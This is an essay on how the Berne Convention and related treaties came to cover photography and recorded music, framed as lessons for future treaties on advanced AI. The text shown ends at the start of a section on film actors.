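# How copyright treaties absorbed photography, recording and the internet, and what this suggests for treaties on advanced AI

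## How international copyright treaties work and how they are changed

The Berne Convention is the main international treaty on copyright. Ten states signed it in Berne in 1886, and by November 2025 it had 182 member states, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2025), the UN agency that administers it. The founders had mainly books, plays, sheet music, paintings and engravings in mind. Over the next 140 years, the members had to settle how copyright should apply to photographs, gramophone records, radio and the internet. They sometimes revised the Convention and sometimes left it unchanged and adopted a separate treaty.

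Some people now want a treaty on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and those expected to follow them. States have already adapted copyright treaties to several new technologies. Supporters of an AI treaty can learn from how long those states took to agree, which international body wrote the rules, and what happened when an important state stayed out.

Copyright treaties are an imperfect comparison for treaties on advanced AI. A copyright treaty obliges states to give authors certain rights, and authors enforce those rights themselves in ordinary courts, usually by suing for money. If a state stays out, foreign authors lose income there. A treaty on advanced AI might instead have to restrict what companies and governments build, and someone would have to check that they complied. The harm from one state staying out could also be larger and harder to undo.

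### The problem in the 1880s

For much of the nineteenth century, a country's copyright law typically protected only its own authors, so publishers could reprint foreign books without permission. American printers reissued Charles Dickens, Belgian printers reissued French authors, French publishers reissued British ones, and British publishers occasionally reissued Edgar Allan Poe. Stephens (2022), in *Copyright’s International Conventions*, gives these examples and calls the practice "legalized piracy". Stanton (1990), in a history of the Convention, notes that many countries saw cheap reprints as a way to spread learning, and that importers of books enjoyed the low prices. The countries most exposed to this reprinting produced a lot of literature and had a neighbour that read the same language, as France did in Belgium.

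Governments first tried to solve this problem with bilateral treaties, in which each country promised to respect the other's copyrights. As these treaties multiplied, the system became complicated. Numa Droz, the Swiss minister who opened the first diplomatic conference on the subject in 1884, mentioned a country that had recently concluded 25 conventions on literary and artistic property. Its authors might have to register and deposit their works 25 times.

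Droz's speech appears in WIPO's *The Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1986), a centenary volume that also traces the idea of a single treaty to writers. The Association littéraire internationale, a private body founded in Paris in 1878, met in Berne in September 1883 and drafted a ten-article convention in four days. The Swiss government circulated the draft to other governments and hosted three conferences, in September of 1884, 1885 and 1886. On 9 September 1886, Belgium, France, Germany, Great Britain, Haiti, Italy, Liberia, Spain, Switzerland and Tunisia signed the Convention. It took effect on 5 December 1887, a little over four years after the writers' draft, for every signatory except Liberia, which did not become a party until 1908.

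### What each member owes to foreign authors

In 1884, Droz asked the delegates to choose between two rules. A state could treat foreign authors as it treated its own, or it could protect them under the law of their home country. The delegates chose the first rule, which lawyers call national treatment. *The International Framework for the Protection of Authors* (Ricketson, 2018) contrasts it with reciprocity, under which two states promise each other's authors an equal level of protection. Under national treatment, foreign authors get the same protection as local authors, however strong or weak that is.

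That alone would let a state with a weak copyright law give foreigners only weak protection. The Convention therefore also sets minimum standards, levels of protection that every member must give to foreign works whatever its own law says. There were few in 1886, including an exclusive right to translate that lasted ten years from publication. Later conferences added more, and the general minimum term is now the author's life plus fifty years.

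Under the 1886 text, authors still had to complete the formalities of the country of origin, such as registration, before claiming protection elsewhere. The members dropped that condition in 1908, and protection has been automatic since then.

All three principles are in the Convention's current text, agreed in Paris in 1971. The official English version is the United Nations' *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1980). Suppose a Belgian novelist publishes a book in Brussels and a firm in Brazil prints it without permission. The novelist can sue in Brazil without having registered the book in either country (Article 5(2)). The Brazilian court applies Brazilian law and gives the novelist the rights of a Brazilian author (Article 5(1)). If Brazilian law protected Brazilian novels for only thirty years after the author's death, the Belgian would still be entitled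 to fifty (Article 7(1)). If Brazilian law protected novels for longer than Belgian law does, the Belgian's protection in Brazil would normally end when the Belgian term did (Article 7(8)).

If the pirate were in Brussels, the Convention would give the novelist almost nothing, because Article 5(3) leaves protection in the country of origin to that country's own law. A member may even treat its own authors worse than foreign ones. Ricketson's example is the United States, which still requires its own authors to register before they can enforce their copyright. But he adds that few governments want to discriminate against their own people for long, so the international minimum tends to become the domestic rule as well.

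### The revision conferences

The founders of the Berne Convention expected to revise it. Article 17 of the 1886 text provided for conferences to introduce amendments that would "perfect the system of the Union". The Berne Union is the body of states bound by any version of the Convention, and each dated version is called an Act.

| Conference | Signed | In force | Among the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
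| Paris | 4 May 1896 | 9 December 1897 | Protection for serial stories in newspapers |
| Berlin | 13 November 1908 | 9 September 1910 | Rights over adaptation and film; no formalities |
| Rome | 2 June 1928 | 1 August 1931 | Broadcasting right; moral rights |
| Brussels | 26 June 1948 | 1 August 1951 | Right of public recitation |
| Stockholm | 14 July 1967 | Copyright articles never | General right of reproduction |
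| Paris | 24 July 1971 | Copyright articles 10 October 1974 | Special terms for developing countries |

Moral rights are the author's claims to be named and to object to distortion of the work. In 1914, without holding a revision conference, the members also signed a short protocol that let them withhold protection from authors of certain non-member states.

The early conferences ran late. The first was due within six years of the Convention's entry into force but met after nine. The Berlin conference was due by 1906 and met in 1908. The Rome conference was due by 1918 but met in 1928, chiefly because of the First World War. The Belgian government called the Brussels conference for 1936, postponed it indefinitely, and finally held it in 1948. Even so, members revised the Convention every ten to twenty years until 1967. At the Stockholm conference that year, they clashed over terms for developing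 countries. The 1971 conference resolved the dispute, and members have not revised the copyright articles since.

### One vote against

A revision of the Berne Convention's copyright articles needs the support of every member that votes. The first text required the "unanimous consent of the countries composing" the Union, so on a literal reading an absent or silent member could have blocked a change. *The Berne Convention revisions for limitations and exceptions to copyright* (2012), a research note from the non-governmental group Knowledge Ecology International, traces the wording through each Act and finds that it stayed the same until 1967. That year the Stockholm conference relaxed the rule to "unanimity of the votes cast", which is now in Article 27(3). A member can therefore still block a revision by voting no, but not by abstaining.

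Suppose 181 of the 182 members wanted to give authors a new right to control the rental of copies, and Liechtenstein alone voted against. The revision would fail, and the other 181 could not add the right to the Convention even for themselves. Liechtenstein does not need this veto to protect itself, because a new Act binds only the states that ratify or accede to it. It could let the revision pass and stay with the old text.

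The Union's administrative articles are easier to change. Members can amend the articles on its assembly, secretariat and budget by three-quarters of the votes cast, or four-fifths for the article on the assembly and for the voting rule itself (Article 26). Once three-quarters of the assembly's members have accepted an amendment, it binds them all, unless it increases what they must pay. Members first used this procedure in 1979, to move the assembly from a three-year to a two-year cycle.

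The unanimity rule is probably only part of the reason the Berne Convention has not been revised since 1971. The Paris Convention of 1883, a sister treaty on patents and trade marks, has no such rule, yet its members have not managed to revise it since 1958, despite four conferences in a row between 1980 and 1984. Ricketson puts more weight on the growth in membership, the split between developed and developing countries, and the pace of technical and economic change, all of which are harder to overcome when unanimity is required. Twelve states attended the founding conference of 1886, and most of those at the next few meetings were European or had been settled from Europe. Vetoes usually happen without a vote, because governments sound each other out for years beforehand and do not call a conference if opposition is plain.

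### Agreements among some of the members

Members can make special agreements among themselves instead of changing the Convention. Article 20, which has existed in some form since 1886 (originally as Article 15), allows such an agreement if it either gives authors more extensive rights than the Convention does or contains other terms that are not contrary to it. A special agreement is one kind of supplementary treaty, a new treaty that adds to an older one without amending it and binds only the states that join.

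In the rental example, the other 181 members could sign a separate treaty. Liechtenstein could not block it, because it would not revise the Convention, and Liechtenstein would take on no new duties. Its authors might even benefit. Under Article 5(1), a foreign author can claim whatever rights a member's law gives its own nationals, so if the 181 wrote the rental right into their ordinary copyright laws, authors from Liechtenstein could claim it too. States that want to limit the benefits of a special agreement to those who join it need permission from another provision of the Convention, such as the rule on comparing terms of protection in Article 7(8).

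Article 20 mainly allows agreements that strengthen copyright. In Ricketson's example, a group of members could agree to protect one another's poetry for the author's life plus a hundred years, because that is more than the Convention requires. They could not agree to cut protection for one another's computer programs to twenty-five years from their making, because Article 7(1) requires a longer term. States that want stronger copyright can therefore proceed without the objectors, but states that want to go below the minimum need to revise the Convention, which a single objector can block. The second half of Article 20 leaves some room for treaties about limitations and exceptions, the uses that the law allows without the owner's permission, so long as the Convention already permits those exceptions. Ricketson places the Marrakesh Treaty of 2013, on books for blind readers, in that category.

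Governments long made little large-scale use of Article 20. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996, written with the internet in mind, is the only multilateral treaty that its drafters expressly labelled a special agreement. It had 118 parties in November 2025.

### Reservations, and several Acts at once

A reservation is a declaration that lets a state join a treaty while opting out of part of it. The Union used to allow these freely. *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works*, a collection of the convention's texts published by WIPO's predecessor, BIRPI, lists the reservations in force in 1966. Thailand had accepted the Berlin Act of 1908 but replaced six of its provisions with older ones, including the old rule on formalities. Iceland, Japan, Turkey and Yugoslavia had kept the early rule on translations, under which an author who published no translation in a given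 language within ten years lost the exclusive right to translate the work into that language.

The 1971 text is stricter. A state that joins must accept every provision, with a few exceptions (Article 30). An existing member may keep its old reservations, a new one may choose the ten-year translation rule, and any state may decline the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes. If a country uses the translation reservation, other members may give its works equally short protection in return. An appendix gives developing countries further options.

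The successive Acts complicate the Berne Convention more than reservations do, because each new Act binds only the states that accept it and the older ones remain in force for others. In October 1966, fifteen years after the Brussels Act came into force, 14 of the Union's 55 members were still bound by the Rome Act of 1928, and Thailand by the Berlin Act. New Zealand accepted the 1971 Act only in March 2019. According to the depositary's list of members, WIPO's *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (2023), nine states had still not accepted the 1971 Act's copyright articles in August 2023. Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan and Zimbabwe remained bound by the Rome Act, and the Bahamas, Chad, Fiji, Madagascar and South Africa by the Brussels Act of 1948. Several of these had accepted only the administrative articles of a later Act, which the members have permitted since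 the Stockholm Act.

Article 32 of the Berne Convention determines which Act two members apply to each other. If both have accepted the 1971 text, they apply that. If one has not, they use the earlier Act they share, so France and South Africa would use the 1948 Brussels Act. Some pairs share no earlier Act. The United States, for example, joined in 1989 and accepted only the 1971 text, so it must apply that text to South African works. South Africa may apply the 1948 text to American works or raise its protection to the 1971 level.

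Letting members remain bound by older versions of the Berne Convention is untidy, but it has allowed the Union to raise its standards without expelling countries that were slow to follow. The differences between versions have mattered less since 1994, when the TRIPS Agreement, a trade treaty, required members of the World Trade Organization to comply with the copyright articles of the 1971 text, except those on moral rights.

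### Four ways to measure the delay

There is no single answer to how long copyright law took to deal with a new technology. Four intervals are useful, and together they make up the time lag. Each starts in the year the technology arrived, meaning the year it became available to the public, and runs to one of these points:

- First mention: states sign a treaty text that names the technology, even if only to exempt it or to leave it to national law.
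- First binding duty: they sign a text that obliges every party to give some protection, whatever its own law says.
- Full protection: they sign a text that puts the new kind of work or use on a level with the established ones, in rights and in duration.
- Entry into force: the treaty that gives full protection takes effect for its first parties.

A treaty can mention a technology long before it imposes a duty concerning it. The protocol to the 1886 Convention mentioned instruments that play music mechanically, such as musical boxes, but declared that making and selling them was not infringement. The date of entry into force also needs careful interpretation, because a treaty in force may bind only a few states. The copyright articles of the 1971 Act took effect in October 1974 for seven countries: Cameroon, France, West Germany, Hungary, the Ivory Coast, Spain and Sweden. The United Kingdom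 followed in 1990.

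## Photography, 1839 to 1996

The French government made Louis Daguerre's photographic process public in August 1839, 47 years before the Berne Convention. When governments began to negotiate the Convention in 1884, they agreed that paintings deserved copyright but disagreed about photographs. They did not require every member to protect photographs until 1908. In 1996 they agreed, in a separate treaty, to protect photographs for as long as paintings.

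### Art or machine

Opponents of copyright for photographs argued that a machine rather than a person produced the picture, and that the photographer had too little room for creativity. They also judged early photographs by the standards of painting and drawing. A memorandum by the secretariats of WIPO and Unesco, printed in WIPO's *Copyright* (1988), sets out these objections. *The Term of Protection for Photographic Works in 2020 Copyright Law*, an article about China, attributes photography's shorter copyright terms to a similar belief, that taking a picture might need no more skill than pressing a button.

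The usual argument for protecting photographs was that the photographer makes choices. In 1884 the United States Supreme Court upheld copyright in Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. The court did not decide whether an ordinary photograph would qualify. In 1921 Learned Hand, a federal judge in New York, held that even the simplest photograph shows the influence of the person who took it.

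European laws already differed. Britain had added photographs to its copyright statute for paintings and drawings in 1862. Germany had passed a separate law in 1876 that gave them five years of protection, and did not class them as works of art. In France, judges decided case by case whether a photograph was artistic enough to qualify for protection.

### The compromise of 1886

At the 1884 conference, the French delegation insisted on adding photographs to the Convention's list of protected works. The German delegates replied that their legislation did not allow this. The committee left photographs out and recorded a wish that members would protect original photographs in future. The minutes, in WIPO's centenary volume, show that even a French delegate asked for less than full protection. Louis Ulbach, also president of the writers' association behind the project, accepted that the others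 might not want to cover "ordinary commercial photography" yet, but asked them to respect photographs that reproduced masterpieces.

France tried again in 1885, with Italy's support. Germany's law was still an obstacle, as were the laws of several other countries, so the committee moved the subject from the main text to the Final Protocol, an annex with the same legal force. Point 1 of the Protocol, reproduced in BIRPI's collection of the texts, required only those countries that accepted photographs as artistic works to extend the Convention's benefits to them, and only as far as their own legislation allowed.

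If French law treated photographs as art, a photographer from Berlin could claim protection in France for up to five years, the term under German law. But a photographer from Lyon had no matching claim under the Convention in Germany, because German law protected photographs, but not as art.

The *Paris Additional Act and Interpretative Declaration* of 1896 closed this gap. Members now had to give foreign photographs whatever protection they gave their own, whether through copyright law or a special statute. The photographer had to complete only the formalities of the country of origin. According to the conference's report, no country had to sacrifice its principles, and having some protection mattered more than its exact kind. A state that did not protect photographs still had no duty to start, but the delegates adopted a non-binding resolution that every member should protect them for at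 least 15 years.

### The first duty to protect

In 1907 Germany replaced its 1876 statute with one that covered works of art and photographs together and doubled the term for photographs to ten years. The next year, a conference in Berlin revised the Berne Convention and added rules on recorded music and film. Article 3 of the *Revised Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1908) applied the Convention to photographs and stated that members "shall be bound to make provision for their protection".

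The duty to protect photographs was limited. The delegates kept photographs out of Article 2, which listed literary and artistic works. According to the WIPO and Unesco memorandum, this left each state free to choose the nature and length of protection. Several delegations wanted a minimum term of 15 years from publication, but national laws differed too widely for agreement. Under Article 7, the law of the country where the photographer claimed protection set the term, which could not exceed the term in the country of origin.

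States could also avoid the new rule by keeping the 1896 rule for photographs. Article 27 let a signatory keep an older provision on any specific point, and Article 25 gave new members a similar choice. Thailand made reservations to the Berlin Act, but not to Article 3.

The Berlin Act took effect among twelve countries in September 1910, according to WIPO's *Convention de Berne revisée pour la protection des œuvres littéraires et artistiques*. Britain deposited its ratification in June 1912, according to the cover of the *International Convention Relative to the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1912).

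### Equal rights, shorter term

The Rome conference of 1928 did not change the rules on photographs. Delegates discussed the term of protection again but decided nothing. A majority rejected one delegation's proposal to allow criminal prosecution only where the photograph carried the author's name and the date of publication.

Photographs entered the list of literary and artistic works at the Brussels conference, 64 years after France first asked for their inclusion. *The Berne Convention* (1948), as revised there, lists them in Article 2(1) and omits the old Article 3. Marcel Plaisant, the conference's rapporteur, said that photographs had "reached the supreme rank of general protection".

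The delegates still disagreed about which photographs deserved that rank. A subcommittee considered limiting protection to photographs that were personal creations. Most delegations did not oppose the idea but saw no reason to single out photographs for a condition that applied to every kind of work. Defining "work" in general would have reopened a wider dispute. Common-law countries such as Britain protected the product of skill and labour, while many continental countries looked for the author's personality in the work. The British delegation opposed a definition because it might lead courts to discriminate between works on merit, and the conference adopted none.

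The Brussels Act also widened the gap between the protection terms for photographs and other works. The Berlin Act had set a general term of the author's life plus fifty years, but members had to apply it only as far as it was consistent with their own laws. The Brussels Act made that term compulsory for books and paintings, while Article 7(3) still let each country choose the term for photographs.

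In 1967, 71 years after the Paris conference had wished for a term of 15 years, the Stockholm revision set a minimum of 25 years from the making of the photograph (Article 7(4)). The minimum took effect only in 1974, through the Paris Act of 1971. Because the term ran from the making of the photograph rather than the photographer's death, a photographer could easily outlive the copyright. The Universal Copyright Convention of 1952, a less demanding treaty sponsored by Unesco, did not require its parties to protect photographs, and those that protected them as artistic works could stop after ten years.

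### National laws in 1988

In April 1988 government experts from 45 states met in Paris to discuss photographs. The memorandum prepared for them shows how far national laws still differed, forty years after Brussels:

- British law protected photographs "irrespective of artistic quality", and many other common-law countries had similar rules.
- Brazil protected only photographs that counted as artistic creations.
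- Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden kept photographs out of their copyright acts and protected all of them, artistic or not, under separate laws.
- Austria, West Germany, Hungary and Italy gave a weaker right to photographs that failed the test for copyright.

In 1957 France limited copyright to photographs of an artistic or documentary character. This led judges to rule on matters of taste, and parliament dropped the condition in 1985. Benin, Burkina Faso, the Ivory Coast, Guinea and Senegal had copied the 1957 rule and still applied it.

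The secretariats proposed treating every photograph as original unless the person taking it had no influence over the result, as with an automatic traffic camera. Several participants supported this, but several others objected that it came close to presuming originality. As a compromise, the secretariats suggested that protection last for the photographer's life plus 25 years. Some experts wanted the same term as for other works, and some reported that their own laws set a shorter term than the compromise. Nothing the meeting adopted was binding.

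### Article 9 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty

The TRIPS Agreement of 1994 still excluded photographs from its fifty-year minimum for works whose term of protection does not depend on the author's life (Article 12).

The change came two years later in the WIPO Copyright Treaty (WIPO, 1996), which was concerned mainly with the internet. Article 9 of the treaty bars parties from applying Article 7(4) of the Berne Convention to photographs. Article 1(4) of the treaty requires them to comply with the Convention's other copyright articles, so the general term of life plus fifty years applies. Article 22 forbids reservations. But under Article 13, a photograph whose term has already run out in a country can stay in the public domain there.

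Many governments gave photographs longer protection before the treaty required it. In 1993 the European Community required its members to protect original photographs for the photographer's life plus seventy years. Other governments did so long after the treaty. China joined in 2007 but gave photographs the general term only when it amended its copyright law in 2020. For Berne Union members outside the treaty, the required minimum is still no more than 25 years.

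### One photograph under three texts

Suppose a Belgian photographer takes and publishes a portrait in 2000, a publisher in another country reprints it without permission in 2030, and the photographer dies in 2040. Belgian law protects the portrait for longer than any of the periods below, so the limit set by the country of origin makes no difference.

If the other country were bound only by the 1908 text, it would have to protect the portrait but could choose for how long. If it chose a term of ten years from publication, like Germany's in 1908, protection would have ended in 2010 and the publisher would owe nothing.

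Under the 1971 text, the country would have to protect the portrait until the end of 2025. The publisher would still not be liable, even though the photographer was alive. If the same person had painted the portrait in 2000, the country would have had to protect it until the end of 2090.

Under the 1996 treaty, a photograph has the same copyright term as a painting. The photographer could sue in 2030, and the heirs could keep licensing the picture for fifty years after the photographer's death.

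### Slow treaties or useful vagueness

| Point reached | Text | Year | Years since 1839 | Years since 1886 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mention | Final Protocol | 1886 | 47 | 0 |
| First binding duty | Berlin Act | 1908 | 69 | 22 |
| Full protection | WIPO Copyright Treaty | 1996 | 157 | 110 |
| Entry into force | WIPO Copyright Treaty | 2002 | 163 | 116 |

These delays could mean that the treaty system was slow. They could also mean that the vague wording of 1886 was useful, because it let states join first and align their laws later.

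The first 47 years are poor evidence of slowness, since there was no Convention to revise and photographs appeared in its first text. The history of the minimum term is better evidence. The members wished for one in 1896, failed to agree in 1908, discussed it without result in 1928 and left duration to national law again in 1948. The last three dates were their only chances in seventy years, and each time a single vote against could have stopped them. The WIPO and Unesco memorandum does not give the number of delegations that resisted in 1908, so the obstacle may have been a small minority.

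Yet slow procedure does not explain the whole delay. The Convention always allowed special agreements that gave authors greater rights, so states that wanted a longer term for photographs could have agreed on one among themselves at any time. They made no large agreement to do so until 1996. In 1988, experts who could discuss the subject without committing their governments still disagreed about the right term.

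There is direct evidence that the negotiators of the 1880s chose loose wording to attract members. The 1885 committee preferred a Union that took in almost every country important in literature and the arts to a small one made up of the most protective countries. The British delegates, Francis Adams and Henry Bergne, reported to London that they had tried to confine the Convention to broad principles, because a detailed text would clash with the laws of many states that might wish to join. The Hongkong Government Gazette printed their report in October 1886.

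Neither document gives photography as the reason, but Germany's position makes the link plausible. At the same 1885 conference, its delegates warned that the phrase "literary and artistic property" in the Convention's title would probably keep Germany out, and the committee changed the title. A firm duty to protect photographs, which German law could not accommodate, might have been just as risky. Germany signed the Convention in 1886, accepted the wider rule in 1896, and in 1908 signed the Act that made protection compulsory.

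That sequence fits the idea that countries join first and their laws converge later, but it does not prove that the Convention changed German law. Photography was gaining acceptance anyway. American courts moved towards protecting almost every photograph between 1884 and 1921, while the United States was outside the Union. The Convention's loose wording also let national laws diverge, as when France adopted its artistic or documentary test in 1957.

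The case for vague treaty terms is strongest for the years up to 1908, when members moved from an optional rule to a general duty to protect photographs within a single generation. The case is much weaker on duration, because the Convention let members protect photographs for as short a time as they liked from 1908 until 1974, and that freedom did not lead to a common term.

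## Recorded music and the separate treaties for performers and record producers

A record usually involves a composer, the musicians who perform the music and a company that makes the recording. The Berne Convention protects only the composer. Its members exempted mechanical instruments in 1886 but gave composers a right over recordings in 1908. Performers and record companies also asked for rights, but organisations of authors kept them out of the Convention. Performers and record companies got a separate treaty in 1961, but it did little for film actors, and governments did not agree on a treaty for actors until 2012.

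### Swiss music boxes

For much of the nineteenth century, music copyright mainly covered printed scores, and few people thought of a music box as a copy of a score. *Copyright Stories* (Egloff, 2018) describes how the music box, invented by a Geneva watchmaker, became a major Swiss export, worth about two million francs a year by 1867.

French music publishers first went to court over a more capable machine, Alexandre Debain's antiphonel. This mechanical piano of 1846 could play almost any piano piece from interchangeable studded boards, and it sold well with arrangements of opera arias. The Escudier brothers, who held the French rights to piano versions of a Verdi opera, won a judgment against Debain and then settled. French courts later required permission to put protected music on such machines.

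France pressed its neighbours to protect French authors. Switzerland agreed to do so in 1864 to secure a trade deal, but it obtained an exemption for music boxes. It insisted on the same exemption in the Berne negotiations, and as a result point 3 of the Final Protocol of 1886 exempted mechanical instruments.

The wording covered more powerful machines as well as music boxes. Thomas Edison had invented the phonograph in 1877, and Emil Berliner patented the gramophone in Germany in 1887. By 1900, player pianos, which read music from a perforated paper roll, were also selling widely. Composers now stood to lose far more from the exemption than they had in the 1860s.

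National laws often followed the interests of local manufacturers. In 1901 the German parliament extended copyright to player pianos imported from the United States but exempted German gramophones and mechanical instruments made in Leipzig.

### Article 13 of the Berlin Act

At the Berlin conference of 1908, Germany asked the other members to remove the exemption. Only Switzerland still defended it, but signed the new text. Article 13 of the *Revised Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* gave composers the exclusive right to authorise the adaptation of their music to mechanical instruments and its public performance on them. The right did not cover music that manufacturers had lawfully adapted in a country before the revised convention took effect there.

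Germany and Britain, the leading record-making countries in Europe, also wanted compulsory licences, which let anyone use a work without the owner's consent in return for a payment. France and Italy opposed them because they feared such licences would end copyright. As a compromise, the second paragraph of Article 13 let each state attach "reservations and conditions" to the composer's right, with effect only in that state. This wording allowed compulsory licences without mentioning them.

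Suppose a Berlin company pressed records of a French song under a German compulsory licence. It could sell them in Germany even if the composer objected. But if French law did not allow such a licence, the authorities could seize any records the company shipped to France without the composer's permission.

Germany adopted compulsory licences in 1910 and Britain in 1911. Switzerland followed in 1922 and also excluded the performance of music by machines from copyright.

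After the phonograph was invented in 1877, states took nine years to mention mechanical music in a treaty and 31 years to require some protection for composers against it. They have never given composers full protection. Article 13 of the 1971 text still lets a state replace the composer's consent to a recording with an equitable payment.

### Two cents a record

The United States was outside the Berne Union, but its 1909 compulsory licence shows how the system works. In February 1908 the Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of a musical work, because a copy had to be something a person could read. Roll makers therefore owed composers nothing, and the same reasoning applied to record companies.

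Congress was already considering a new right for composers. But the Aeolian Company, by far the largest maker of piano rolls, had signed long-term contracts with eighty leading music publishers for exclusive use of their catalogues. *Copyright Problems of the Phonograph Record Industry* (Diamond, 1962) explains that these contracts raised fears of a monopoly. A study by the law professor Harry Henn, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960), adds that Aeolian obtained them in return for taking the publishers' case to the Supreme Court. In 1906 a lawyer for rival manufacturers had told Congress that these companies would agree to pay composers if every manufacturer could use the music.

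The US Copyright Act of March 1909 roughly followed that plan. The copyright owner of a piece of music could decide whether anyone recorded it. Once the owner had allowed one recording, anyone else could make another by paying a royalty of two cents on each copy manufactured, such as a record or a piano roll.

If a publisher let one company record a song in 1912, it could not stop a competitor from recording it too. The competitor could use the compulsory licence and pay two cents for each record it pressed, or $1,000 for 50,000 records. Two cents a record was therefore the most the publisher could charge. According to Diamond, record companies usually released the record first and then requested a licence, which publishers routinely granted.

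The rate was still two cents in 1962. Critics said inflation had made it obsolete. Its defenders replied that a dollar bought more recorded music than it had in 1909, and that higher sales had greatly increased composers' total royalties.

Congress chose reciprocity over national treatment, giving foreign composers the recording right only if their countries gave Americans similar rights. Henn notes that several countries modelled their compulsory licences on the American one. But Germany and Britain had argued for such licences in Berlin before Congress acted, so they may have had the idea independently.

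### Performers and record companies seek rights

Recording threatened musicians' jobs. Cinemas had employed pianists and orchestras to accompany silent films, and radio stations had hired ensembles. Sound film and broadcasts of records replaced many of them. Record companies complained that radio stations needed only a few records to reach a large audience, and sales fell.

Some performers argued that their interpretations made them co-authors of the music. At the Rome conference of 1928, Italy proposed extending copyright to performers, but France fiercely opposed the idea and the conference rejected it. SACEM, the French society that collects royalties for composers, feared that its members would have to share their income with a growing number of people.

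Musicians' unions also had doubts about individual rights, because these would mainly help soloists and conductors. They wanted a lump-sum payment for the broadcasting and public playing of records, which would fund free concerts and give unemployed musicians work. *On the history of international and Cuban neighbouring rights* (Aguilar, 2017) summarises research by Rasmus Fleischer that also traces the proposal to the loss of live work. The unions took their case to the International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, employers and trade unions make decisions together. BIRPI, the office that ran the Berne Union, accepted that the subject was the ILO's responsibility.

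Record companies formed a lobby, the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), at a congress in Rome in November 1933. The Italian industrial confederation, then a Fascist body, had invited them. Amedeo Giannini, who led the congress, argued that making a record was an artistic achievement by the company, which chose the music, the performers, the room and the position of the microphones. He thought the musicians' contribution did not deserve copyright.

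Italy called a diplomatic conference on producers' rights for December 1935. It never took place, because Italy invaded Ethiopia that October and the League of Nations imposed sanctions. In 1939 the International Labour Organization proposed a convention for performers. Italy responded by convening experts in Samaden, Switzerland, who drafted a rival treaty that put producers first. The Second World War stopped work on both.

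At the Brussels conference of 1948, France again kept performers and record companies out of the Berne Convention. The delegates adopted only non-binding wishes urging governments to look for ways to protect record producers and broadcasters, and to continue studying the protection of performers.

### From the ILO to Rome

After Brussels, the musicians' international federation asked the ILO to resume its work. IFPI objected, and it could block a treaty there because the ILO needed the agreement of employers as well as unions and governments. In October 1949 an ILO meeting told the organisation's secretariat to cooperate with BIRPI and to start from the Samaden drafts. This was a forum shift, in which parties move a negotiation from one international body to another to get a different result.

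The next draft favoured the record companies. Experts whom BIRPI convened in Rome in 1951 proposed exclusive rights for record producers and broadcasters but only collective claims to compensation for performers. The work had not moved entirely away from the ILO, which sponsored its own proposals in Geneva in 1956. Unesco and the Berne Union arranged an alternative draft in Monaco the next year. The three organisations then brought governments together in The Hague in 1960 to agree on one text.

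The Rome Convention, adopted on 26 October 1961, was the first worldwide treaty on related rights, which are the rights of performers, record producers and broadcasters as distinct from those of authors. It came 33 years after Italy's proposal for performers and 84 years after the invention of the phonograph.

### What the Rome Convention provides

The *Rome Convention* (1961), published by WIPO, gives record producers the right to authorise or prohibit the copying of their records (Article 10). Performers get only "the possibility of preventing" certain uses (Article 7). This is weaker because a state can provide it through criminal law, without giving performers a right that they can license or sell. Protection for both groups lasts at least twenty years (Article 14).

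A singer from one member state who performs in another can stop someone from secretly recording her concert and from copying that recording. If she agrees to make a record, she cannot stop a radio station from playing it. Under Article 12 the station must make a single equitable payment, but each state can decide whether the money goes to performers, to the producer or to both. If she agrees to sing in a film, Article 19 takes away all her rights under Article 7. Film producers had insisted on controlling their productions.

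Even these terms were partly optional, because Article 16 lets a state refuse to apply Article 12, or limit it. Niger and the Republic of the Congo, two of the first six parties, refused it entirely. Britain exempted recorded music in hotels and non-profit clubs, unless guests or visitors had to pay to hear it. France later declared that it would not apply Article 12 to records from producers outside the Convention, so American record companies have no claim under the Convention when a French station plays their records.

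The negotiators also protected authors' position. Article 1 states that nothing in the Convention affects copyright in literary and artistic works. A state can join only if it belongs to one of the main copyright treaties, the Berne Convention or the Universal Copyright Convention (Articles 23 and 24), and it ceases to be a party if it leaves both (Article 28).

The Rome Convention is easier to revise than the Berne Convention, because a revision needs the votes of only two-thirds of the states attending the conference, including two-thirds of the existing parties (Article 29). Yet the parties have never revised it, which is further evidence that a unanimity rule is not the only obstacle to revision.

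The Convention took effect on 18 May 1964 for the Congo, Ecuador, Mexico, Niger, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Many states that signed in 1961 took far longer to ratify it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the protection of performers, producers of phonograms* lists ratifications by France in 1987, Spain in 1991 and Belgium in 1999. India has signed but not ratified. About 100 states had joined by July 2026, but the United States had not.

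### The Phonograms Convention

On 29 October 1971, governments in Geneva adopted a shorter treaty for record producers alone, the *Convention for the Protection of Producers of Phonograms Against Unauthorized Duplication*. "Phonogram" is the treaties' word for a sound recording. In the preamble, the governments expressed concern at "widespread and increasing" copying without permission.

The main duty in the Phonograms Convention is to protect record producers who are nationals of other parties against the making, import and distribution of unauthorised copies meant for the public (Article 2). A state can do this through copyright, unfair competition law or criminal penalties (Article 3). Any fixed term of protection must be at least twenty years (Article 4). The convention does not require radio stations to pay for playing records, and it gives performers no rights of their own. States can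 join without belonging to a copyright treaty.

The United States was eligible to join the Rome Convention because it already belonged to the Universal Copyright Convention. But Article 26 required a joining state to have laws that already protected performers, producers and broadcasters, and US law fell far short. In 1961, federal copyright covered the music on a record but not the recording itself.

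The Phonograms Convention required much less. On 15 October 1971, two weeks before the treaty opened for signature, Congress gave new sound recordings federal copyright protection against copying. According to the official American text of *The Convention for the Protection of Producers of Phonograms Against Unauthorized Duplication* (1971), the United States deposited its ratification in November 1973, and the treaty took effect for it on 10 March 1974.

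### Film actors and the Beijing Treaty

The WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty of 1996 strengthened performers' rights in sound recordings but again left out performances in film and television. Delegates tried to include them that year but failed. A conference in 2000 on screen performances alone also ended without a treaty.

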